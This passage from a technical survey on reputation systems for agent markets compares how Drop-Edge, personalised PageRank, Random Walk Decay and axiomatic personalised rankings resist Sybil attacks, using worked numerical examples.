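Seuken and Parkes had already answered this objection in their 2014 paper, *Sybil-proof Accounting Mechanisms with Transitive Trust*. They show that the impossibility still holds when the attacker's preparatory work is counted against its gain, but they have to replace single-report responsiveness with a stronger premise, *strong transitive trust*. Under this premise, once an agent v has done enough work for s, it can vouch for any number of newcomers that have worked for it, and s will serve each of them in turn. The work v must do is then fixed, while the work its fake identities receive grows with their number.

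Stannat and colleagues measure cost and profit in two ways. In terms of work, the cost is all the work that the attacker's identities have done for honest agents, and the profit is all the work they receive in the long run. Nobody can calculate the second amount in advance, because it depends on who asks whom for work in future. They therefore use scores as a proxy:

profit = sum of the scores that honest viewers give to all the attacker's identities

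cost = sum of the scores they would give if all those identities merged into one agent

The merger removes the reports that the identities made on one another, leaving only what the attacker earned from honest agents. An attack is strongly beneficial if it yields a profit at zero cost, or if profit divided by cost grows without limit as the attacker adds identities. It is weakly beneficial if profit and cost are both positive and the ratio stays below some constant.

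In the running example, with s as the viewer, the loop gives v and x a total score of 2.83. If they were merged, they would score 0.425, so the ratio is 6.67, the maximum for PageRank at a = 0.85.

The definitions of Stannat and colleagues and those of Cheng and Friedman do not imply each other. Stannat and colleagues call their definitions stronger because these sum scores across identities, while Cheng and Friedman's value- and rank-Sybil-proofness do not. But seeded PageRank keeps the ratio bounded and still fails both of Cheng and Friedman's conditions.

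### Fake identities side by side and in a chain

Stannat and colleagues then identify two properties that do make a rule vulnerable. Both build on a stronger version of single-report responsiveness, which requires an agent to have a positive score whenever a chain of sufficiently large reports leads from the viewer to that agent.

A rule is *parallel-report responsive* if, in addition, a newcomer that has worked for v does not lose score when another newcomer does the same. Agent v can then claim that m fake identities each worked for it directly. By symmetry the fakes all score the same, and by parallel-report responsiveness none scores less than a single fake would. Their total is therefore at least m times the score of a single fake, while the work v has done for s stays the same. Stannat and colleagues show that this attack is strongly beneficial if the rule also satisfies independence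 of disconnected agents. To express the gain as work received, they assume, as Seuken and Parkes did, that the fakes score high enough for s to serve them.

*Serial-report responsiveness* applies to chains in which x1 claims to have worked for v, x2 claims to have worked for x1, and so on. It requires that each new member score at least as much as the previous one and that earlier members lose nothing, so the chain's total score is also unlimited. This second theorem does not need symmetry.

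PageRank has neither property. Suppose v has a score of 0.425. In a parallel attack, v reports only on m fake identities that make no reports, and their scores total 0.361 for any m because PageRank splits v's trust among its reports. In a serial attack, the fake identities form a chain and score 0.361, 0.307, 0.261 and so on. Trust decays at each step, so even an infinite chain totals only 2.41.

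### Conditions for resistance

To guarantee resistance, Stannat and colleagues turn these properties around. They prove that no attack is strongly beneficial in terms of scores if a rule meets five conditions:

- *Path-responsiveness:* an agent has a positive score only if a chain of reports leads to it from the viewer.
- *Parallel-report bound:* fake identities side by side have no larger total than the first would have alone.
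- *Convergence of serial reports:* the scores along an endless chain have a finite sum.
- *Multiple-path response bound:* if several chains lead to an agent, its score is no more than the total it would get by splitting into separate agents with one chain each.
- *Bounded transitive trust:* the score that reaches an agent along a chain is no higher than the lowest score any member of the chain gives the next. With several chains, these limits add up.

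The proof unfolds any network of fake identities into a tree. The parallel-report bound limits each layer, and the sum over layers converges as it does for a chain. This step also uses a sixth condition, missing from the theorem's list, that the second fake identity in a chain scores no more than the first would alone.

Stannat and colleagues cite PageRank as a rule that satisfies the parallel-report bound, but it does so only if the attacker makes no other reports. If v keeps its report on h, one fake identity gets 0.181, half of the 0.361 that v passes on. Two fake identities get 0.241 between them and nine get 0.325, so adding identities raises the total above what one would get alone. The total never exceeds 0.361, however, and limiting the total an agent can pass on would be enough to limit the parallel attack.

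The theorem guarantees only that the ratio of profit to cost is finite and does not establish how large it can be. Stannat and colleagues defend this loose standard by arguing that an attacker who wants to receive unlimited work from others must also contribute unlimited work. Their argument requires a further property they call *weak representativeness*, which means that whenever the ratio is finite when measured in scores, it is also finite when measured in work.

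Personalised PageRank lacks this property, which is why it looks safe when one adds up scores but not when one adds up work. Stannat and colleagues attribute its apparent safety to the fact that no score can exceed 1. This is not quite sufficient, because that limit alone would allow a thousand identities to each score almost 1. PageRank is protected because each viewer's rescaled scores add up to at most 1.

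Fake identities only partly explain why the attacker can receive unlimited work. PageRank does not lower an agent's score when it receives work, so an honest agent at the top of the ranking would also receive unlimited work for a finite contribution. The profit formula overstates what the attack adds because it counts all the work the attacker's identities receive, including work that v would have received without the attack.

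### Limiting how much trust an agent can pass on

Seuken and Parkes's 2014 paper also contains positive results, under restrictive assumptions. The results assume that all work is of equal quality and that only the two parties to a transaction can observe it. A trusted centre collects reports but cannot verify them, and nobody can tie a payment to the work it pays for. The results also assume that agents have no relationships before they start working for one another, that each viewer serves the agent with the highest score, and that a fake identity costs a tiny amount to create.

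They start with a rule called *Drop-Edge*, which scores an agent by the maximum flow from that agent to the viewer minus the maximum flow in the other direction. The maximum flow is the most that can pass along chains of past work if no link carries more than the amount of work it represents. To remove the incentive to lie, Drop-Edge ignores all reports by agents that are currently asking the viewer for work.

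Agent v can get around this by making no requests itself while its fake identities make them. If v has done ten units of work for s and claims to have received ten from each fake, every fake starts with a score of 10. Some attack of this kind is unavoidable because Drop-Edge satisfies strong transitive trust.

The remedy is *weak transitive trust*, which requires only that v can pass its trust to one newcomer. Seuken and Parkes give two variants of Drop-Edge that meet this condition. In Variant 1, the viewer s keeps a separate allowance for v's recommendations. The allowance rises by one for each unit of work v does for s and falls by one whenever s serves someone because of v's link. In Variant 2, each unit of work s does for an agent v vouched for reduces v's own credit instead.

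The table shows how this affects an attacker that has done ten units of work for s, if s serves every agent with a positive score.

| Rule | Most that v and its fake identities can collect | What the rule gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Drop-Edge | No limit | Resistance to strongly beneficial attacks |
| Variant 1 | 20 units | Resistance to weakly beneficial attacks |
| Variant 2 | 10 units | Misreport-proofness |

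Under Variant 1, v can use ten fake identities to take one unit each, which exhausts the allowance, and then collect ten more units under its own name. Fake identities can therefore at most double v's return.

Variant 2 prevents this double use but discourages honest reporting. If v truthfully reports that k worked for it, and s then serves k, v's own score falls, so v would do better not to report the work. The formula also needs a correction because it counts work that v collects itself against v twice, once by reducing v's credit and once through the flow in the other direction. As written, it lets v collect only five units alone but ten through fake identities.

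Seuken and Parkes prove that, given symmetry around the viewer and independence of disconnected agents, no rule can combine weak transitive trust, misreport-proofness and resistance to weakly beneficial attacks. Any two of the three are possible. With a constant score, for example, agents gain nothing from false reports, but there is no transitive trust. Even then, if the viewer breaks ties at random, an attacker can improve its odds of being chosen by having more identities ask for work.

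### Which premise an agent system could give up

A designer of an agent market therefore has to decide which premise its buyers need least. Independence of disconnected agents is the worst one to drop. If idle identities could lower everybody's scores, as in the rule that halves them, an attacker would lose the incentive to promote itself but could easily harm the whole market.

Dropping symmetry around the viewer means using outside evidence, such as proof of ownership, to distinguish an honest newcomer from a fake one. The attack then fails at the step where x takes k's place. However, somebody has to check the evidence, and even honest newcomers stay at the bottom without it. A payment receipt would not be enough, since v can pay its own fake identity.

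A market could also make scores less responsive to single reports. Seuken and Parkes's 2011 paper describes a wrapper for an existing rule. The wrapper removes every possible set of up to K agents in turn, recalculates the scores each time and gives each agent its lowest result. If no agent's influence can exceed a limit set by the work it has done, strongly beneficial attacks with K or fewer fake identities fail.

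They suggest K = 2 for networks where most people control a home and a work internet address and a third would be expensive. With 1,000 agents, K = 2 already requires 500,501 calculations. Newcomers also need more than two supporters, and if agents meet at random, the chance of having K reports falls exponentially with K. Where one transaction can register 182 agents, no practical K would be large enough.

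Misreport-proofness is easier to give up when agents have a reason to recommend others even to their own disadvantage. Seuken and Parkes point to credit networks, in which an agent that vouches for another pays for what the other consumes and relies on it to repay. An agent therefore gains nothing by vouching for its own fake identity. But these networks depend on existing relationships, which strangers in an open market lack.

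For most agent markets, the least harmful premise to drop is that an agent can recommend any number of others at full strength. PageRank already drops it by dividing an agent's influence among those it recommends. This keeps the total score of the attacker's group bounded, but it weakens the recommendations of honest agents with many good suppliers. If v recommends one provider, it passes on 0.361, but if it recommends a hundred, each gets 0.0036.

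That protection is adequate where money or votes depend on the group's total, but not where buyers hire by threshold or rank, because the loop still works there. Drop-Edge offers a possible way to stop the loop, which is to ignore an agent's own reports whenever that agent is asking for work.

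## Replacing one axiom: counting only the first visit

Drop-Edge ignores the reports of agents that are asking for work. A similar change to PageRank ignores an agent's reports when computing that agent's own score, but still counts them in everyone else's. *Random Walk Decay Centrality* (Wąs, Rahwan and Skibski, 2019) proposes such a rule and proves that, like PageRank, it is the only rule satisfying a short list of axioms.

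Their definition uses a random walk that follows reports until it reaches an agent that makes none. If B is the total starting trust, the score of v is

RWD(v) = B · (sum over steps t = 0, 1, 2, … of a^t · probability that the walk reaches v for the first time at step t).

PageRank has the same formula but adds up the probabilities of all visits to v, not just the first. The factor a^t is the chance that the stopping walk used earlier for PageRank is still going after t steps. If the total starting trust is 1, Random Walk Decay is therefore the probability that this walk ever visits v.

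In the earlier formula PR(v) = A/(1 − r), Random Walk Decay is A, the trust that reaches v for the first time. To calculate it quickly, Was deletes v's own reports and takes v's PageRank in the remaining graph. Where reports form no cycles, no walk returns, so the two rules agree. In the running example, both give 1 to s, 0.786 to h and 0.425 to v.

### Two theorems with five axioms in common

Wąs and colleagues characterise both rules with lists that share five axioms:

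- *Locality* is the property from the earlier proof: an unconnected part of the graph has no effect on v's score.
- *Sink Merging* applies to two agents that make no reports and that no common agent leads to. If they merge, their scores add up and no other score changes.
- *Directed Leaf Proportionality* fixes the decay. There is a constant a > 0 such that if u has made no reports and then makes one on an isolated agent v, v's score rises by a times u's score.
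- *One-Node Graph* gives a score of 1 to an agent that is alone in the graph and has a starting trust of 1.
- *Random Walk Property* says that v's score may depend only on the total starting trust and on the probabilities that the walk makes its first, second or any later visit to v at each step.

The sixth axiom is different for each rule. With Edge Swap, the only rule that satisfies the list is PageRank. With *Lack of Self-Impact*, it is Random Walk Decay. Lack of Self-Impact requires that if G′ is the graph after v withdraws one of its reports, then

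F(v; G′) = F(v; G).

The five shared axioms determine the score of every agent that makes no reports. Wąs and colleagues prove this by breaking down the walks that lead to such an agent into simpler graphs, each a path with cycles attached. Adding Lack of Self-Impact determines the other agents' scores too, because any agent can then withdraw all its reports without changing its score. If Edge Swap is added instead, the remaining scores follow from opening cycles one at a time, as in the proof of the six-axiom theorem.

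Each list of axioms allows only one rule for a given a, and PageRank violates Lack of Self-Impact, so no rule can satisfy all seven axioms. A designer has to choose between Edge Swap and Lack of Self-Impact.

Edge Swap forces the decay factor a below 1, but Lack of Self-Impact does not. A rule that counts first visits without decay still gives finite scores and satisfies the second list of axioms, so the restriction to a < 1 comes from the definition of Random Walk Decay. A designer should keep the restriction, because without decay an attacker could pass its full score to every member of an endless chain of fake identities.

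Replacing one axiom with another also works only with this list. Random Walk Decay violates two of the six axioms in Was and Skibski's theorem, Edge Swap and Node Redirect. To see why it violates Node Redirect, suppose a seed p with a starting trust of 1 reports on u and w, and both report back on p. With a = 0.85, u and w score 0.665 each, for a total of 1.33, but if they merge, the merged agent scores only 0.85. The total is higher before the merge because a walk that visits both u and w counts once for each. An owner can therefore raise its combined score by splitting one agent into two identical copies, although each copy scores less than the original.

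### Support that comes back to its source

A small graph shows that Random Walk Decay violates Edge Swap. Agents v and x report on each other, and u reports on w. Only v and u have starting trust, 1 each. Under Random Walk Decay, v and u both score 1, so Edge Swap would let them trade targets without changing any score. But after the trade, u reports on x, x still reports on v, and v's score rises to 1.7225. The report from x now adds 0.7225 to v's score because x's trust comes from u, whereas it added nothing when that trust came from v itself.

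Wąs and colleagues describe this as rewarding diverse support. In one of their examples, two agents each lead a small group and receive a report from a member of their own group. If the two members swap targets, so that each reports on the other group's leader, the leaders' PageRank stays at 7.06, but their Random Walk Decay scores rise from 4.15 to 4.46, above the 4.40 of the largest group's leader.

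"Diverse" is slightly too strong a word here, because the rule discounts only trust that has already passed through the agent being scored. Three copies of one program, each with its own starting trust, still count as much as three separate firms.

Compared with PageRank, the rule does penalize one suspicious pattern of links. In his thesis, Was applies both rules to a network of characters in *Les Misérables*, where two characters link to each other if they meet. With a = 0.9, Bishop Myriel ranks second by PageRank and sixteenth by Random Walk Decay. Most of the characters linked to him have no other links, so walks keep returning to him. An attacker that exchanges reports with a cluster of fake identities creates the same pattern.

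### The loop no longer pays

Wąs and colleagues consider only what an agent can do with its own reports. The analysis of fake identities is older, because Hopcroft and Sheldon had proposed essentially the same score in 2007 as a reputation system. They named it after the *hitting time*, the number of steps a restarting walk needs to reach an agent. If p is the probability of reaching the agent before the first restart, the expected hitting time is

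(1 − p)/((1 − a) · p),

which comes to about 9 steps for v and 1.8 for h. A higher p always means a shorter hitting time, and Hopcroft and Sheldon use p itself as the score. It equals Random Walk Decay when the total starting trust is 1. They proved limits on manipulation but no uniqueness theorem.

Random Walk Decay counts only A, the part of a PageRank score that an attacker cannot change if new identities start with no trust and no honest agent has reported on them. Under these conditions, a walk reaches a fake identity at least one step after it reaches v, so the fake identity's score is at most a times v's. In the running example, v's score stays at 0.425 after the loop attack, and the fake identity x gets 0.361.

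This argument works on every report graph, so Random Walk Decay is value-Sybil-proof when newcomers get no starting trust. It is also the only rule that satisfies its axioms, up to the choice of a, and it passes trust along reports. Uniqueness and Sybil-proofness are therefore compatible when the attacker wants a higher score for one identity.

The sum of the scores behaves differently. In the table, the attacker v no longer reports on h and passes all its trust to its fake identities. Each member of a ring reports only on the next member.

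| Attack | v's score, PageRank | v's score, Random Walk Decay | Group total, PageRank | Group total, Random Walk Decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.425 |
| Loop with one fake identity | 1.53 | 0.425 | 2.83 | 0.786 |
| Ring with 9 fake identities | 0.529 | 0.425 | 2.83 | 2.28 |
| Ring with 49 fake identities | 0.425 | 0.425 | 2.83 | 2.83 |

Both rules cap the group's total score at 1/(1 − a) times the trust that first reaches v. An attacker can reach this cap with one fake identity under PageRank, but needs many to get close to it under Random Walk Decay, which counts each identity only once per walk. Needing many identities is a small obstacle where they cost almost nothing. With a = 0.85, an attacker paid in proportion to score can still collect nearly 6.67 times what v earned.

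Fake identities that score below v also remain useful for one-off fraud. If buyers hire anyone who scores above 0.3, the first two members of a chain behind v qualify.

Traupman proposed a stricter rule, RAW, in the same year as Hopcroft and Sheldon. In RAW the walk may not revisit any agent until it restarts, so an agent gains nothing from loops either. But RAW scores an agent by its share of all the walk's steps, so v can raise its share by leading walks into dead ends, which keeps them from visiting others. Traupman bounds this gain at a factor of 1/(1 − a³), or about 2.6 at a = 0.85. Random Walk Decay prevents this because nothing after the first visit to v affects v's score.

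### When fake identities bring trust of their own

The protection depends on where walks start and whom honest agents report on. If every identity has a starting trust of 1, as in the earlier table, and 100 fake identities report on v, Random Walk Decay gives v a score of 86.4. This is far below PageRank's 311, but the score still grows by 0.85 with each additional fake identity. Liu and colleagues call this a *restart-capture attack*, because the fake identities capture walks at the walks' starting points.

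Hopcroft and Sheldon give a general limit for scores when starting trust totals 1. If an attacker's score was p and its fake identities hold a share ρ of the starting trust, its new score is at most (1 − ρ) · p + ρ. With ρ = 0 it cannot gain. As ρ approaches 1, the attacker can reach almost 0.85 and push every honest agent towards 0. This led Liu and colleagues to study a personalised version in which every walk starts at the viewer. They proved that an attacker's best strategy in this version is to drop its reports on others and create no fake identities. Of the five rules they compared, only this one had that property.

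Their proof assumes that honest agents never report on the fake identities. They argue, much as Traupman did, that an attacker does better to collect honest agents' reports under its main name. That is right for a single score, but splitting the reports can lift more identities above a hiring threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.5, and the seed s reports once on h and twice on v, which has served s twice. Then v scores 0.567 and a fake identity that v reports on scores 0.482, so only v can be hired. If v had served s once under each name, and the two identities reported on each other, both would score 0.524 and could be hired.

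The gain can be larger. In a ring of m identities that each receive an amount c of trust from honest agents, every member scores

c · (1 − a^m)/(1 − a).

Ten mediocre services with 0.1 each would rise to 0.535 each. Separate owners can also raise their scores by colluding. Two agents that each receive 0.425 and report only on each other score 0.786 each, which is much less than the 2.83 they would get from PageRank but almost double the 0.425. Lack of Self-Impact limits what an agent can gain from its own reports, but not what it can gain from the reports of colluders who have trust to give.

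### Rank can still change hands

Lack of Self-Impact prevents v's reports from changing v's own score but lets them affect its rivals' scores. When v withdraws its report on h in the running example, h's score still falls from 0.786 to 0.425, which ties it with v.

The rule looks safer than this in the main illustration in Wąs and colleagues' paper. Eight agents form two rings of four, u1 to u4 and v1 to v4, and each agent reports on the next in its ring. Three more reports connect the rings: v4 reports on u4, u3 on v3 and u2 on v2. Every agent has a starting trust of 1, and a = 0.8. Agent u1 ranks fifth under both rules before it adds a report on u4, the agent that reports on it.

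| | PageRank of u1 | Random Walk Decay of u1 |
|---|---|---|
| Before | 4.81 (5th) | 3.72 (5th) |
| After | 6.56 (2nd) | 3.72 (5th) |

Under PageRank, the new report creates a short loop and lifts u1 to second place. Under Random Walk Decay, the report cannot change u1's score. Its rank also happens to stay the same, because u4 rises from 3.68 to 3.94 and overtakes it, while u2 drops from 3.75 to 3.02 and falls behind it.

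Now suppose that, in the original graph, u1 withdraws its only report, the one on u2. Its score is still 3.72. But much of the trust that reached the other ring had passed through u1, so the two leaders fall from 4.67 and 4.43 to 3.58 and 3.66, and u1 moves from fifth place to first. Wąs and colleagues argue that an agent whose reports cannot affect its score has no incentive to manipulate them. That is true if the agent cares about its score, but an agent that cares about its rank can gain by withdrawing a report, as u1 does here.

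Fake identities become useful again when agents cannot withdraw their reports, for instance because the reports are payments on a public ledger. Suppose s reports twice on v and once on h, and v reports on h. Agent h scores 0.765 and v scores 0.567. If v keeps its report on h and adds one on a fake identity, it passes only half as much trust to h, whose score drops to 0.524. One fake identity is therefore enough for v to overtake h, so Random Walk Decay is not rank-Sybil-proof.

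Hopcroft and Sheldon show that agent v can take away only the part of a rival's score that came through v, and that this part is never larger than v's own score. So v cannot overtake an agent with at least twice its score. In the running example, v cannot overtake s, which has a score of 1, whereas under PageRank v could pass s with a single fake identity. They also show that, among agents whose scores are at least 1 + γ times v's, at most 1/((1 − a) · γ) can lose their lead over v. For agents at least 50% ahead and a = 0.85, the limit is 13. Both limits also hold when v creates fake identities without starting trust.

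The effect may be much smaller in well-connected markets. Liu and colleagues simulated 500 agents that had each dealt with 50 others, and withdrawing reports barely changed anyone's rank. A single fake identity raised an attacker by roughly 70 places under personalised PageRank, but brought no such gain under personalised hitting time.

They also measured how often honest buyers' deals succeeded when each buyer chose the highest-scoring agent from a random 5% of the market. There were 100 agents, and each attacker had ten fake identities. In sparse graphs, where each agent had dealt with 5 others, personalised hitting time gave the best results once more than 4% of agents were attackers, while PageRank did slightly better with fewer attackers. In dense graphs, where each agent had dealt with 30 others, personalised hitting time did best once more than 10% were attackers, and a plain average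 of ratings did best with fewer. The networks were artificial and designed to make trustworthy agents more likely to find one another, so the percentages may not carry over to a real agent market.

Even so, the best strategy in these simulations is to report on nobody. An agent that does this gets no useful personalised scores from its published reports, but it can still keep and use private records. A market that adopts the rule must therefore give agents another reason to report, or take its reports from records that agents cannot withhold. Drop-Edge removes the rank incentive more directly by discarding competitors' reports. Agent h would then score 0.425 against v whatever v reported, but v's recommendation would be discarded even when it is honest.

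Random Walk Decay also takes more computing than PageRank, because each agent's score requires a graph without that agent's reports. Hopcroft and Sheldon avoid solving each graph separately by calculating PageRank once, estimating each agent's return probability r by simulating short walks from it, and multiplying its PageRank score by 1 − r. Estimating 1 − r to within 5% with 99% confidence takes about 23,000 walks per agent by their formula, if agents cannot report on themselves. The total work grows in proportion to the number of agents.

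### The same score for delegated votes

This score also arises in liquid democracy, a form of voting in which members of an organisation can vote on an issue themselves or let a delegate vote for them, and the delegate can pass the votes on. In *Power in Liquid Democracy*, Grossi, Nitsche and colleagues (2026) study the version in which each member names at most one delegate and can suspend the delegation at any time by voting directly. They prove that if every member delegates with probability p, the number of votes a member can expect to cast when voting directly equals that member's Random Walk Decay score, with a = p and a starting trust of 1 for everyone.

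A member with two direct delegations, for example, has an expected weight of 1 + 2p. A member at the end of a chain of two delegations has 1 + p + p², which is less because the more distant vote arrives only if both of the others delegate. A voting platform could therefore measure the decay factor from its members' behaviour, whereas the designer of a reputation system has to choose it.

PageRank gives strange answers here when delegations form a cycle. If two members delegate to each other and p = 0.5, PageRank gives each a weight of 2, as if each could always count on both votes. Random Walk Decay gives 1.5, since the other member votes directly half the time. PageRank also gives 2 to every member of any larger cycle. Such cycles need not be attacks, since like-minded members form them so that all their votes count as long as one of them turns up.

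Grossi and colleagues prove that Random Walk Decay is the only measure of power that satisfies five axioms. Locality and Lack of Self-Impact are the same as before, and two others closely correspond to Directed Leaf Proportionality and One-Node Graph. The fifth, *Endpoint Reassignment*, replaces Sink Merging. It requires that if a member moves its delegation from one non-delegating member to another, the combined power of those two stays the same and nobody else's changes. The theorem does not need the Random Walk Property, which is the most technical axiom on the 2019 list and the hardest to justify on its own.

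This simpler list works only because each member delegates to at most one other. Agents in a market usually report on several others. For such graphs, Grossi and colleagues fall back on the 2019 characterisation, but they say it is unclear whether all its axioms have an intuitive meaning for voting. Their setting also has the weakness that restart capture exploits, because every member starts with one vote. Each invented member that delegates to v adds p to v's expected weight, so the platform has to verify its members by other means.

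## Rankings that take Sybil-proofness as an axiom

Random Walk Decay stops an agent from raising its own score, but the agent can still climb in the ranking by withholding a report from a rival. In *An Axiomatic Approach to Personalized Ranking Systems*, Altman and Tennenholtz (2010) included resistance to such moves and to fake identities among their axioms, then worked out which ranking systems satisfy them all.

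In *The Axiomatic Approach to Ranking Systems*, Altman (2007) concluded that no reasonable ranking shared by everyone removes every incentive to misreport. But for personalised rankings, where an attacker cannot copy the viewer, he obtained what he called a "surprisingly positive result".

### Four axioms for one viewer's ranking

Altman and Tennenholtz study rankings rather than scores. An agent either reports on another or does not, so repeated reports make no difference. A rule takes the report graph and a viewer s and ranks all agents, with ties allowed.

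*Self-confidence* requires the viewer to rank strictly above everyone else.

*Transitivity* requires better-placed reporters to produce a better-placed agent. Take two agents v and w, neither of them the viewer. Suppose we can pair every agent that has reported on v with a different agent that has reported on w and ranks at least as high. Then w's support covers v's. The axiom comes in three strengths:

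- *Quasi-transitivity:* w ranks at least as high as v.
- *Strong quasi-transitivity:* in addition, w ranks strictly higher if v has at least one reporter and each of v's reporters ranks strictly below its partner.
- *Strong transitivity:* w ranks strictly higher if even one of v's reporters ranks below its partner, or if w has a reporter left over.

In the running example, s has reported on both h and v, and v has reported on h. Strong transitivity ranks h above v because h has another reporter besides the one it shares with v. The two weaker versions allow a tie.

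*Ranked independence of irrelevant alternatives*, or ranked IIA, requires the order of two agents to depend only on how their reporters rank against one another. For example, if two lower-ranked reporters outweigh one higher-ranked reporter in one graph, they must do so in every graph. The axiom covers only agents that a chain of reports connects to the viewer, excluding the viewer itself.

*Strong incentive compatibility* means that an attacker v cannot reduce either the number of agents ranked above it or the number ranked above or level with it. The second condition is needed because of ties. If v shares third to fifth place with two others, moving to a certain fourth place would leave its average place unchanged, but v would prefer the move if it dislikes fifth place more than it values third. Altman and Tennenholtz prove that a rule satisfying both conditions gives no incentive to attack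 to any agent that never prefers a lower place.

### What counts as an attack

The attacker v may change its own reports, add fake identities, or do both. If it only adds identities, it can arrange the reports among its identities as it likes, but the group as a whole must keep v's old reports on outsiders. The combined attack removes that restriction. It is equivalent to changing v's reports first and then adding the fake identities, so a rule that resists each attack separately also resists the combination.

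Fake identities may also duplicate incoming reports. After the attack, an honest agent that had reported on v may report on v, on a fake identity, or on several of them at once. In a market, for example, a provider can serve the same buyer under two names. Cheng and Friedman's attacker is weaker. As Loiseau describes it, that attacker can divide incoming trust among its identities in any way but cannot change the total.

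The running example shows that no rule can satisfy all three of self-confidence, strong transitivity and strong incentive compatibility. Strong transitivity ranks h above v. If v withdraws its report on h, both agents have s as their only reporter, so they must tie, and v has one fewer agent ranked above it. Altman and Tennenholtz exclude strong transitivity for a different reason, its conflict with ranked IIA, and use strong quasi-transitivity instead.

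### Ranking by distance

The simplest rule that satisfies all four axioms orders agents by *distance*, the length of the shortest chain of reports from the viewer. Agents that no chain reaches come last.

In the running example, h and v are both at distance 1 and tie behind s. If v carries out the loop attack with a fake identity x, h and v stay at distance 1 and x enters at distance 2, so the order of s, h and v does not change. Adding another thousand fake identities would not change it either.

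The shortest chain to v ends at v, so v's reports can't shorten it. v also can't increase the distance to any agent that is no farther from the viewer than v, because the shortest chain to that agent doesn't pass through v. A fake identity with duplicated reports is no closer to the viewer than v, since only agents that had reported on v can report on it. Distance is therefore rank-Sybil-proof too, even against this stronger attacker.

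The other axioms are easy to check. Only the viewer is at distance 0, and the order of any two other agents the viewer can reach depends only on each one's highest-ranked reporter.

### A family of rules

Distance is not the only rule that passes. Altman and Tennenholtz prove that the following three statements about a rule are equivalent:

1. It is a *strong count system* for some function r.
2. It satisfies self-confidence, strong quasi-transitivity, ranked IIA, and strong incentive compatibility when agents can change their own reports.
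3. It satisfies the same axioms when agents can change their own reports and add fake identities.

A strong count system ranks agents first by their distance from the viewer. For agents at the same distance, it compares each agent's highest-ranked reporters among those one step closer to the viewer, and the agent whose best reporters rank higher comes first. If the best reporters tie, the system counts them for each agent and compares r(m), where m is the count and r is a nondecreasing function from whole numbers to whole numbers with r(m) ≤ m. Agents that no chain reaches all tie for last place.

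If r is always 1, the rule ranks by distance alone. If r(m) = m, every additional best reporter counts, which gives the finest ranking in the family. The theorem therefore allows infinitely many rules, as the PageRank theorem does with its free decay factor. But they all rank by distance first, so r only determines which ties in distance are broken.

More surprisingly, the second and third statements are equivalent. Given the other three axioms, a ranking that prevents agents from gaining by changing their own reports also resists fake identities.

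One direction of the proof extends the argument for distance. In a strong count system, an agent v's place depends only on reports from agents closer to the viewer than v is, and v's own reports and fake identities cannot affect them.

The other direction has two main steps. The first shows that one agent ranks above another if its highest-ranked reporter ranks above the other's. Suppose some rule ranked agent y at least as high as z, although z's highest-ranked reporter ranked above y's.

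1. Build a graph of chains leading away from the viewer. Strong quasi-transitivity makes the agents on each chain rank lower with every step.
2. Arrange the reporters of y and z along these chains. Agent y then ranks at least as high as its own best reporter.
3. Let that reporter withdraw its report on y. Its own position must not change, so y still ranks at least as high.
4. Repeat until y has one reporter left. Strong quasi-transitivity now puts y below that reporter, which is a contradiction.

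The second step shows that weaker reporters don't affect the ranking. To compare z with y, Altman and Tennenholtz build a graph in which some of z's weaker reporters are ranked equal to y. When one of these reporters withdraws its report on z, the reporter's own position must stay the same. So z cannot have moved relative to that reporter, and therefore cannot have moved relative to y. Once all these reports are withdrawn, only the number of best reporters can still affect the comparison. Quasi-transitivity ensures that having more of them never lowers an agent's rank, and ranked IIA makes the tie-breaking the same in every graph.

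None of the four axioms is redundant. For each one, the paper gives a rule that satisfies only the other three.

| Axiom that fails | Rule that satisfies the other three | Order in the running example |
|---|---|---|
| Self-confidence | Reverse distance: the farther from the viewer, the better | h and v level, then s |
| Strong quasi-transitivity | The viewer first, everyone else level | s, then h and v level |
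| Ranked IIA | Path count: distance, then the number of shortest chains | s, then h and v level |
| Strong incentive compatibility | Recursive in-degree: the number of reports received, then the rank of the best reporter | s, h, v |

The first two rules have no practical use. Recursive in-degree is sensible among honest agents, but v needs only two fake identities reporting on it to pass h, because it then has three reports to h's two.

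### Where personalised PageRank fails

Altman and Tennenholtz define personalised PageRank by a restart probability, which equals 1 − a, where a is the decay factor. Their scores are the ones used here multiplied by 1 − a, so the ranking is the same. For every a strictly between 0 and 1, personalised PageRank violates quasi-transitivity, ranked IIA and strong incentive compatibility. It also violates self-confidence if a is 1/2 or more.

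Self-confidence can fail when the viewer s reports on x and x reports only on itself. The viewer then scores 1 and x scores a/(1 − a), which is 5.67 at a = 0.85. If agents cannot report on themselves, x can use a partner and score a/(1 − a²), which is 3.06 at the same a, and self-confidence then holds only for a below 0.618. A footnote in the paper gives 0.618 as the bound on the restart probability, but it is the bound on the decay factor a. The restart probability only has to exceed 0.382.

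The score fails the next two axioms, quasi-transitivity and ranked IIA. Suppose s reports on p and q, p reports on t and u, and q reports on w. Agents p and q tie at 0.425. Since t and w each have one reporter, and those reporters tie, both axioms require t and w to tie. But p splits its trust between two agents, so t scores 0.181 and w scores 0.361. The same splitting kept an attacker's group total bounded in earlier sections.

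In the same graph, t can raise its score to 1.204 by reporting on itself, which moves it from joint last place to first, ahead of the viewer. In the order printed in the paper, t overtakes only u, which is correct when a is below 1/2.

The paper's counterexample with a fake identity depends on a duplicated report. Agent s reports only on p and q, which score 0.425 each. Then p creates p′, which also gets a report from s and passes its trust to p. Because s now divides its trust three ways, q falls to 0.283, while p rises to 0.524. Cheng and Friedman's attacker could not gain this way, because p and p′ would have to share p's original half of the trust, leaving p with at most 0.425. But the loop needs no duplicated report, and it raises p to 1.53 while q stays at 0.425. Personalised PageRank is therefore not Sybil-proof under either definition of the attack.

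### Too many agents on one level

Altman and Tennenholtz admit that ranking by plain distance is of little use in a typical social network, because the second and third levels contain so many people.

Ranking by distance can leave most agents tied. As a rough example, suppose each of 500 agents has dealt with 50 others chosen at random, and both sides report on each dealing. The viewer then has 50 agents at distance 1 and nearly all of the other 449 at distance 2. Payment records can produce even more ties. In the graph that Ramji and colleagues use, a buyer reaches a new provider through a provider it has already paid and another customer of that provider. Every candidate is exactly three steps away, so distance would not order them at all.

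The finer strong count systems help with this. The paper illustrates them on a graph with three levels, relabelled here so that each agent's digit is its distance from s. Agents 1a and 1b both report on 2a, while 2b and 2c each have one reporter on the first level. On the third level, 3a has a report from 2a, 3b from 2a, 2b and 2c, 3c from 2b and 2c, and 3d from 2c.

| Rule | Order after s (= marks a tie) |
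|---|---|
| Distance | 1a = 1b, 2a = 2b = 2c, 3a = 3b = 3c = 3d |
| Strong count, r(m) = m | 1a = 1b, 2a, 2b = 2c, 3a = 3b, 3c, 3d |
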